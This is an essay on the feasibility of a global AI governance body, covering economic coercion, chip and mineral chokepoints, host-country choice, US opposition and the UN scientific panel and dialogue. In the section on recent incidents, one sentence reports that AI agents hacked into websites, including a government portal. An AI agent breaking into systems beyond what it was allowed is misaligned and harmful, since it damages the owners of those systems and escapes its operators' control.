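# Can a Global AI Governance Body Work? Economic Coercion and the Choice of Host Country

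## What a global AI body, economic coercion and a seat are

A global AI body is an intergovernmental organization, open to all states, that has some role in governing artificial intelligence. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed dozens of them, and in July 2026 a group of states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create one. It is unclear whether such a body could work, because states use tariffs, sanctions, visas and access to technology to pressure one another. A government that fears for its exports or its supply of chips may vote as a stronger state wishes, or stay away. It is also unclear how much the choice of headquarters matters, though the host country controls the border that delegates have to cross.

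### Six tasks, and whose consent they need

"Global AI body" can refer to very different organizations. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects forty-nine proposals for new ones, from a panel of scientists to a watchdog that could halt unlawful attempts to build advanced AI. Most of their proposed work falls into six tasks. The last column of the table concerns the frontier states, whose companies train the most capable AI models. These are chiefly the United States and China.

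| Task | What the body does | Existing organization of this type | Does it need the frontier states' consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for talks | Brings governments together to agree on aims and non-binding norms | G20 | Not to meet, but the talks mean little without them |
| Scientific assessment | Sums up the evidence on capabilities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | No, though their companies hold much of the data |
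| Standards | Writes technical rules for states or firms to adopt | International Civil Aviation Organization | Not to write them, but to apply them at the frontier |
| Sharing of technology | Gives poorer states access to models, computing or training | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries | Yes, for the most advanced technology |
| Inspection | Checks on site whether states keep agreed limits | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes |
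| Joint laboratory | Pools money and staff for research | CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory | Not to found it, but in practice to equip it |

A forum, a scientific panel or a standards committee can start work without a frontier state, but it has less to work with. *International AI Institutions* reports a criticism by Bak-Coleman and others, who point out that climate scientists have rich data, whereas researchers on digital technology often cannot get access to theirs. The review also cites von Ingersleben's mildly hopeful observation that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones.

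Inspection is harder, because an inspector has to get into a building or a computer. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, judges that neither frontier state will allow that at present. The United States has no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The IAEA, the usual template for AI inspection, offers its members help with civilian nuclear technology as well as inspecting them. An AI body might attract members the same way, but only if the technology's owners agree to share it.

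Middle powers, the states with some influence over AI supply, markets or diplomacy but no lead in frontier models, could found a joint laboratory without asking anyone else's permission, much as twelve European states founded CERN. But a frontier laboratory needs very large numbers of advanced chips, and the sellers need export licences, so it would still need the consent of the governments that issue them.

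### Economic coercion and its borders

Economic coercion means threatening or imposing economic harm, such as tariffs, sanctions or denied technology, to change another state's conduct. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), which allows the Union to retaliate, defines it unusually precisely. Under Article 2, coercion exists where a foreign country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the Union or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and thereby interferes in "legitimate sovereign choices". The act can be as slight as expressing a position, so a tariff threat over a vote in an international organization would qualify.

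Officials applying the regulation have to weigh how severe the measure is, whether it belongs to a pattern of interference and how much it interferes with sovereignty. They also consider whether the foreign country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The rules protect only the Union and its members, and others don't have to accept the wording, but the criteria help with cases that a one-line definition leaves open.

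Ordinary bargaining is the first of these. A government that keeps its tariff on cars until its partner cuts a duty on beef is withholding a favour, and if the talks fail, the partner is no worse off than before. Coercion makes the target worse off for refusing. A plan by Trager and others, which *International AI Institutions* summarizes, is close to the line between the two. An international organization would certify that a jurisdiction meets AI oversight standards, and states would put up trade barriers against any jurisdiction that lacks a certificate or has uncertified AI in its supply chains. To a state outside the scheme, that is a threat of lost exports unless it changes its laws. A defender could reply that the barrier applies to everyone on published terms and guards against a real danger. Under the European criteria, the judgment would depend largely on whether AI safety already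 counts as an internationally recognised concern and whether the members had seriously tried to negotiate first. The defence weakens as the barrier extends further beyond AI products.

Aid that a state offers as an inducement leaves the recipient better off if it accepts and no worse off if it declines. But after years of receiving aid, a recipient can be worse off if it declines. Suppose a rich state gives a poorer one free computing time, the poorer state's hospitals and tax offices come to run on it, and the donor then ties next year's allowance to how the poorer state votes. The donor can describe this as a new offer, but the recipient faces the threat of a loss, which is more serious the longer it would take to find another supplier.

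Sanctions that the UN Security Council orders under Article 41 of the UN Charter are coercive in the everyday sense, but they count here as enforcement of a common rule because all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Iran is the borderline case. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure to restore UN sanctions that had lapsed under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, so states disagree about whether the restrictions are binding law or plain coercion. The United States and China each hold a veto in the Council, so it can never authorize sanctions on either state against its will.

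In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) separates measures that aim to change a government's policy from measures that aim only to weaken a rival. He puts American export controls on advanced chips for China in the second group. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, described their purpose as keeping "as large of a lead as possible", and China could not have ended them by changing how it voted. They would become coercion if Washington offered licences in return for a concession. Part of the Trump administration has favoured making China dependent on American chips, which would make such threats more effective. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting China "addicted" to them.

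### Chokepoints, and who controls them in AI

A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain or network that one or a few states control and can close to others. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the standard account of how chokepoints arise and why they give power.

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because a service becomes more useful as more people use it and because well-connected nodes have better information. As a result, a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Nobody planned this pattern as a weapon, and it lasts because no single user gains by leaving alone.

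Each hub is also in some state's territory. That state can read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies running it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the idea in terms of bargaining, with an actor exploiting its position in an embedded network to gain an advantage over the others in it.

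The main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it by 2016. As long as they agreed, the United States and its European allies could obtain SWIFT's data and shut a country's banks out. The United States could also collect a great deal of information from the internet, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut another state off. Its economy was the same size in both cases, which is why Farrell and Newman treat network power as separate from having a large market and from one trading partner's dependence on another.

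Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had instead expected dependence to run in both directions and the gaps in networks to fill over time. The gaps are filling to some extent. According to Fishman, China's cross-border payment system now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries, far fewer than SWIFT has but enough to fall back on in a crisis.

A second reason for care is that the 2019 theory rests on detailed histories of financial messages and internet traffic, and does not cover commodities that many suppliers sell. Chips and minerals need a separate test. Fishman's test for a true chokepoint has three conditions: one country or a group of close allies holds a dominant share, typically near 90 percent; buyers can find no substitute in the short term; and the country in control can inflict much more harm than it suffers. Medical masks did not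 meet the second condition. The United States got about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year of the outbreak. Access to the American consumer market, which tariffs restrict, does not meet the first condition, because the United States takes only about 13 percent of the world's imports.

Advanced AI chips pass this test. Nvidia, an American company, has more than 85 percent of the market by Fishman's figure. It designs its chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. TSMC held a record 72.5 percent of all contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The next largest, Samsung of South Korea and China's SMIC, had 5.9 and 5.4 percent, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, a report on the same data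 in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. These shares cover both old and new kinds of contract chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the newest ones. American export rules also cover many chips from foreign factories that use American technology, which gives the US government a say over which chips leave Taiwan.

The factories in turn depend on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the finest circuits. After American pressure, the Dutch government has not licensed their export to China. The United States is the state most eager to cut off access to this hub, but the hub is in the Netherlands, so cutting off access takes both governments.

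Cloud computing, the renting of computers over the internet, is less concentrated than Fishman's other examples. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26 percent of the world market, Microsoft 19, Google 16, and Oracle and China's Alibaba 4 each. With the smaller American firms on the list, the American share is about 74 percent. European governments have already begun paying for "sovereign clouds" out of American reach.

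Frontier models have no market-share figure as clear as these, but investment gives a rough idea. Chatham House reports private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and puts China's AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but together the two countries outspend everyone else. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can close a customer's account at once, but no company can take back weights it has published, so access to models is harder to cut off than access to chips.

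Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are China's strongest source of economic leverage. China refines roughly 90 percent of them. It earned $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares that with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 percent of the American supply of a single element, neodymium, would reduce US output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. A new mining project typically takes nine years to start producing.

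The United States leads in chip design, models and cloud services, China leads in refined minerals, and two important manufacturing steps take place in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Almost every state that might join a global AI body is therefore exposed to economic pressure from Washington or Beijing, and those two are exposed to pressure from each other. Moving the body's headquarters would not change where chips are made.

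### Seat, host country and legitimacy

An organization's seat is its legal headquarters, and the host country is the state where the seat is located. The organization and the host country sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that covers immunities, entry for delegates and the settlement of disputes. An organization can do much of its work outside the host country, as the UN does in Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi while keeping its headquarters in New York.

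Founders sometimes choose a seat to stay out of a rivalry. Farrell and Newman recount that SWIFT was based near Brussels to avoid the one between New York and London as banking centres. *International AI Institutions* records that Erdélyi and Goldsmith have proposed an AI organization "hosted by a neutral country", partly to limit political conflict. The Belgian seat kept SWIFT out of the banking rivalry, but SWIFT still became an instrument of American and European sanctions, which is a reason not to expect too much from a neutral host.

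The seat may also affect a body's legitimacy, which can be normative or perceived. Normative legitimacy is the right to make rules, and arguments about it concern fair procedures, accountability and whether the people bound by the rules had a say. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among states and publics that a body has that right, which can be studied through surveys and government behaviour. Many American legislators might reject a body in Shanghai solely because of its location, even if it gave every member an equal vote and published all its decisions. States and publics could place undeserved trust in a body in Geneva while a few rich states wrote its rules. The seat would therefore probably affect mainly perceived legitimacy. It also affects normative legitimacy when a host keeps some delegates out, because their states then lose their say.

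### Four tests of feasibility

Whether a global AI body "can work" involves four questions: whether states create it (formation), whether the states that matter join (participation), whether it can decide under pressure (decision), and whether strong members obey even when doing so hurts them (compliance).

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, passed the test of formation but failed the other three. It began work in 1920, but the US Senate rejected the treaty that contained its founding covenant, and the world's largest economy never joined. In 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member. The League voted for economic sanctions but left out oil, which the Italian army could hardly do without. Britain and France feared a war with Italy, and American companies, outside the League's reach, could have supplied the oil anyway. Italy, which held a permanent seat on the League's Council,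 ignored the League. By May 1936 it had taken the Ethiopian capital, and in July the League dropped the sanctions. The absence of the US had made it harder to agree on strong sanctions, and the weak ones made it easier for Italy to defy the League. Having many founding members is poor evidence that a body will pass the other tests.

How well a body has to do on the four tests depends on its task. A scientific panel can be useful with modest participation and hardly any compliance, since it gives no orders. An inspectorate has to do well on all four with the states that are most able to use economic coercion.

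### The bodies of late 2026 and five views of them

States have already started several international efforts on AI. They signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Pax Silica, a non-binding US-led coalition on AI supply chains, dates from December 2025. Observers disagree about what these efforts can achieve. Some think the rivalry between the United States and China rules out any meaningful global body. Others put their hopes in a universal body under the UN, or in an open organization hosted by China. Some think a coalition of willing states should begin and press the rest to join. Others think no arrangement will last until Washington and Beijing agree with each other.

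## The view that rivalry rules out a global body

The argument that rivalry rules out a global AI body has three premises. AI gives the states that lead in it a decisive economic and military advantage. No state will put an asset like that under outside control. And the strongest states can punish others for trying to build controls without them. If all this is right, any global body will either lack the leading states as members or have no power over them.

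The US delegate stated the first premise openly in February 2026, telling the UN General Assembly that technologies such as AI "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the case for the other two in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He points out that checking compliance means showing outsiders the models, or at least telling them how large a model is and how much computing went into it. Earlier agreements on civil technology mostly avoided secrets of this kind, so he expects an AI agreement to be as hard to reach as a disarmament treaty. Engineers have made progress on ways to verify limits, but rivals this suspicious of each other may not trust the results. As for punishment,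 middle powers need American chips and models, and Washington would distrust any government that followed a Chinese-led process.

### Why rivals keep racing

Game theory makes the argument more precise. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, describes AI development as a contest in which each competitor does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. In a single round, everyone races. But states deal with each other repeatedly, and cooperation can survive if they retaliate against cheating.

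In the textbook version, two states choose every year between restraint and racing. Each gets R if both hold back, P if both race, and T if it races while the other holds back, where T is larger than R and R is larger than P. Each promises to race forever once the other has cheated. Let d be the value a state puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's, between 0 and 1. Restraint then holds if

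d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, d must be at least 0.5. If racing alone is worth 21 instead of 5, the minimum rises to 0.9, and if cheating also goes unnoticed for two years, it rises to about 0.95. If the winner gains a permanent advantage, the loser may never be able to retaliate. The sceptics' case therefore depends heavily on how large and lasting an AI lead is, and on how quickly a rival would notice cheating.

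Dasdan scores AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs, and judges it less favourable than successful arms control on most of eight dimensions. These scores are his own judgments, although the theorems in the paper are computer-checked. It is unclear whether racing is each side's best reply. Dasdan cites Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, who noted in 1978 that some rivals prefer restraint as long as they expect it from the other side. If Washington and Beijing are in that position, they lack reassurance, which a global body could help to provide.

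### Leicht's political windows

Leicht agrees that many of AI's dangers call for international action, but he objects to what he calls a priori governance, meaning institutions and treaties that states set up before powerful AI arrives. He thinks its advocates treat the problem as an incentive puzzle that a clever enough design could solve, when the leading states don't want a deal at all. The United States can regulate at home, and it has no regulatory standard to export. Most of what it wants from allies, such as factories, military bases or help with export controls, has little to do with governing AI.

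He also argues that governments disagree about how important AI is. His main example is the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced American chips. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union's members between tiers, yet neither India nor the EU fought hard to change it. Leicht infers that their diplomats hadn't grasped what was at stake. They may also have expected the rule to be short-lived, and Trump did repeal it.

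Even a perfect compromise might not survive the negotiations. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about product markets. When AI became a prominent political issue, heads of government took over from the officials handling the law, reopened the bargains those officials had made, and nearly stopped the law from passing. A global treaty would take longer to negotiate, and governments would probably change their minds about AI several times before signing it.

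Leicht instead expects a posteriori governance, in which leaders make narrow deals during a crisis, when their interests suddenly align. His model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Reasonable arguments had not stopped the naval race after the First World War, but by 1922 Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. For AI, the trigger might be a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, a ruinously expensive race, or mass migration after economic disruption. He recommends that researchers write short, modular proposals that leaders can use at a crisis summit, and that they teach governments such as those of Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India more about AI beforehand.

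His other precedent, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, weakens his case against building institutions early. The negotiators could rely on inspectors from the IAEA, which states had founded during the Cold War, decades before anyone needed it for this purpose. Without experienced inspectors, a deal made in a crisis would have been much harder to verify. Leicht concedes that the Iran deal did not last and that reactive governance needs preparation, but he would prepare texts and people rather than organizations. The precedent suggests that some routine technical capacity is also worth building, even while the major powers are uninterested.

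### What the United States has said

American reluctance predates the second Trump administration. In March 2024 the Biden administration led negotiations on a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored, but the administration did not want new UN institutions to follow. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, reported on a confidential paper that American diplomats had sent to other governments. The diplomats called proposals for new panels, funds or other mechanisms "premature" and did not accept that "the UN system should be at the center of multilateral AI work". They thought existing agencies could do more. The Food and Agriculture Organization, for instance, could study AI's uses for food security.

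The Trump administration objects to a global body in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a UN debate, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as Axios (2025) reported. Five months later in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out. He described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

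Also in February 2026, the United States forced a recorded vote on the 40 experts nominated for the UN's scientific panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

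The administration has not refused all cooperation. As Brookings noted, it signed the Delhi Declaration from India's summit alongside China and the other G7 countries, although it had declined to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he also said officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

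By autumn the United States was also planning to press other G20 members not to create any new bodies for governing AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would do this in talks leading up to the leaders' summit in Miami in December. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

On November 19, 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow anything that stifled it. Reports of his remarks differ on one important word. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, says he opposes "any form of robust regulation". Neither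 wording leaves room for a strong global regulator, but the first leaves room for strict national laws, while the second seems to rule those out too.

### Impossible or undesirable

People often confuse the claim that a global body is impossible with the claim that it would be bad. Leicht thinks preventive governance is nearly impossible and regrets it, while Kratsios claims a global body would be bad. Evidence against one claim need not count against the other. A change of government in Washington could make a body possible without making it wise, and proof that regulation does little harm to innovation would not by itself persuade rivals to negotiate.

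The claims are also in some tension. If a global body were certain to fail, the United States would have little reason to lobby against one at the G20. Its lobbying suggests that it thinks other countries could build one that has real effects. A body without enforcement powers can still matter, because its standards may guide what governments buy. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, a worry that makes sense even if no international body ever inspects a laboratory.

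The administration still wants common standards. An executive order from the same month set the goal of spreading American technology, standards and "governance models" worldwide, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States was not imposing global standards, and a country that buys American systems does so by choice. But if most countries end up running them, American companies and regulators will settle many questions that a global body might otherwise have discussed. At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, Helberg proposed a similar alternative in which free-market economies would form partnerships that treat AI mainly as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

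### Several institutions instead of one

A milder version of the sceptical view holds that many overlapping institutions would work better than one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, examined the history of other international regimes and found arguments on both sides. A central organization is more efficient and carries more political weight, but it can also be slow and brittle, and stricter rules make it harder to get states to join. They concluded that much would depend on the central body's design, and advised watching whether a fragmented system was organizing itself or was "simply inadequate".

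In 2023 a single organization briefly looked attractive. OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Klein and Patrick (2024) wrote in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that interest had faded within a year. They expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping arrangements with no single authority on top, like the treaties, funds, scientific panels and clubs that deal with climate change. Different bodies could specialize, each with the members its task required, and governments could start with non-binding agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty.

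Klein and Patrick also foresaw that, without anyone in charge, institutions could duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and states that disliked one forum could move to another or set up a rival. They called cyberspace a cautionary tale because discord among the major powers had badly split its governance.

States have since built much of what was predicted in 2020, both good and bad. The UN has its panel and its dialogue, more than 90 countries and organizations endorsed the Delhi Declaration, and WAICO has grown up around China and Pax Silica around the United States. The predicted danger of rival forums has plainly arrived too. Brookings' July briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats the year's meetings as a sign of division. By the 2020 test, the system is organizing itself fairly well for talks and scientific assessment, but it is inadequate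 for inspecting frontier laboratories. Adding forums won't fix that while neither frontier state will let inspectors in.

### How well the premises hold

The advantage from AI may be less durable than the first premise requires. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, the temptation to race alone (T in the formula above) is smaller and restraint is easier to sustain. A sceptic can reply that test scores are weak evidence of who has more chips or puts AI to better military use, and that a few months' lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. The figures are evidence against a lasting lead, but they don't show that racing isn't worthwhile.

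Abiri, a legal scholar, also argues that governments and companies chose to treat AI as a race, and that they use this idea to resist regulation. He calls the resulting policy of dropping safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice." It makes sense only if leads last, if rules slow innovation substantially, and if speed improves security on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. He writes that companies report that clear rules can streamline development, and that deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI more likely for everyone. His evidence on innovation comes partly from environmental law, which he credits with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD, but this is a loose analogy for frontier AI.

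The sceptics reply that a policy choice by the strongest state is still an obstacle for everyone else, and that a state which stops racing alone gives its rival a chance to get ahead. Abiri's argument also concerns regulation in general, so a government could accept all of it, pass strict laws at home and still refuse to answer to an international body. That government would remain exposed to dangerous systems from abroad. This is the best reason for it to want an agreement, but it would want one only if it could check that others were complying.

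The two frontier states take different public positions on outside control. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China may be sincere, but it runs little risk of having to accept inspectors while the United States is opposed. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for government review before release. So the American government does not object to outside review of a company's model if it conducts the review itself.

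Recent incidents have not changed this. By November 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories had reported similar cases. These are small versions of the shocks that Leicht expects to create opportunities for political action. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

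The evidence on punishment is mixed. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the UN panel despite Washington's objections, and so did most poorer states that voted. But the panel imposes very little on the United States, which has fought other proposals harder. In 2025, it threatened states before a vote on shipping emissions, and they postponed the decision. A body able to restrict American companies would probably face similar pressure.

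The conclusion that a global body must be empty or toothless therefore applies much better to an inspectorate than to a scientific panel, which gives no orders.

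## The view that a universal body under the United Nations can work

Supporters of a UN body accept that inspectors will not enter frontier laboratories soon. They would start with a scientific panel and a regular forum, which need less consent, and add stronger functions as governments' trust grows. The UN has set up both the panel and the forum since 2025.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the case in July 2026 when he opened the forum's first session in Geneva. In the UN transcript, *Setting the Scene*, he called the spread of AI an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". He said that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures, and that the longer they waited, the harder it would be to loosen the hold of a few companies and countries. He added that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect no one.

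The plan to start small comes from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres appointed in 2023. In their 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, they examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Their recommendations included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a training network and a global fund. They did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect or enforce, but they thought states might need one later if the risks became more serious. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the scientific panel the direct product of their work. The network and the fund are less advanced. By July 2026 more than 20 states had nominated centres for the network, and Guterres was still preparing his proposals for the fund.

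### The argument from equal votes

A poor state has little to offer and could lose a lot when it bargains alone with the country that supplies its chips. In the UN General Assembly, its vote counts as much as that of the United States, and it can form a bloc with other states. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, has 134 members, or 69 percent of the Assembly. If they all vote together, they reach the two-thirds majority the UN Charter requires on important questions. China presents itself as their ally. When the UN launched the forum in September 2025, China warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations", CSIS reported.

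This equality extends even to Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people. One of its nationals sits on the scientific panel, and its ambassador will co-chair the forum in 2027. Critics of the Assembly object that India, with more than 1.4 billion people, also has one vote. But weighting votes by population would give India and China together about a third of the total, which would do little to reassure small states. The objection also matters less because the Assembly can't make binding rules on AI.

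Equal votes protect weak states less well when their votes are public. No state asked for a vote on the resolution that founded both bodies, so none had to take sides in public. The February 2026 vote on the panel's members, which the United States lost by 117 to 2, put every government's choice on record. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations, Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, saying the nominee had links to a state-owned bank. Another 72 members did not vote, but this is not evidence of pressure because governments miss votes for many reasons.

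The majority is also limited to the powers the Assembly has. The 117 states could appoint a panel over American objections, but they could not force an American company to show the panel a model.

### How the panel works

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, none can work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Governments can nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General draws up the list and the Assembly appoints the members. Guterres reported in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The members include two Americans and two Chinese. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist,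 and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

The panel summarizes existing studies in one report a year, with shorter briefs in between. It does no research of its own and can't tell governments what to do. Its mandate excludes military AI, and therefore much of what the United States and China are competing over.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicize the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. But recommendations are hard to avoid, and the panel (2026) comes close to making one when it calls a UN platform for talks among frontier developers, governments and scientists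 "one promising option".

### The forum, from Geneva to New York

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

Guterres spoke in Geneva of 193 nations taking part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives a lower count of 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement found by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia: AI has great promise if countries build capacity and weigh the risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment; human rights, and children in particular,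 need protection throughout; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs also acknowledged continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as the Center on International Cooperation (2026) reports in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to Brookings. A forum in which every state has an equal voice may therefore spend more time on sharing AI than on restraining it. That would suit most members but disappoint anyone who hopes the forum will grow into a safety regulator.

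The Dialogue's next session is in New York on May 3–4, 2027, with ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will inform a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states promised to create the panel and the Dialogue. At that review the Assembly can renew both, change them or let them lapse. The resolution calls the Dialogue annual but schedules only the 2026 and 2027 sessions, so its future is less secure than that of the panel, whose members have terms until February 2029.

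The work has no single location. The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, each time alongside an existing UN event. In Geneva this was the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. In New York it will be a forum on science and technology for development. The ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, lead the Dialogue's secretariat. The Assembly takes the formal decisions in New York, where delegates depend on American visas. The panel has little need for a physical base, as it produced its first report in more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person.

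The panel's secretariat was disputed. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for the Group of 77, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies compete for mandates and donors. Governments therefore preferred to draw on many agencies rather than leave the panel to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, but other agencies supply most of the rapporteurs, and the drafting staff answer to the panel on content.

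### The two bodies on the four tests

Both bodies were successfully set up while the Trump administration was in office. Participation is better than American statements suggest. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke in favour of adopting AI and economic growth. But sending an official to a two-day meeting does not commit a government to anything, and the objections to the panel still stand.

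The panel has done better than the Dialogue at reaching decisions. It delivered its report on time and included findings that the leading companies may not welcome, such as that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The Dialogue has not yet had to decide anything difficult, because the co-chairs could write the Geneva summary themselves. In New York, governments will have to agree on a text, and the United States has been urging the G20 not to create any new bodies.

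There is little to comply with so far. Guterres has asked AI companies to disclose their systems' carbon emissions and use of water and land, and to test, before release, any products that children can access, but neither request is legally binding. On disclosure, he reported only that a few companies had taken first steps.

### Whether the climate panel is a good precedent

Critics correctly say that the two bodies bind no one, depend on voluntary funding and cannot inspect frontier laboratories. Supporters reply that assessment and discussion do not need the consent that inspection does. An assessment is useful to a government that lacks experts, whether or not the US government approves of it. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Supporters often point to the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, which has worked this way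 for decades.

| | IPCC | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1988 | 2025 |
| Members | 195 governments | 40 experts |
| Who approves the main findings | Governments, line by line | The experts |
| Time for a full assessment | Six to seven years | One year |
| Money | Voluntary contributions from governments | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts, including from foundations |

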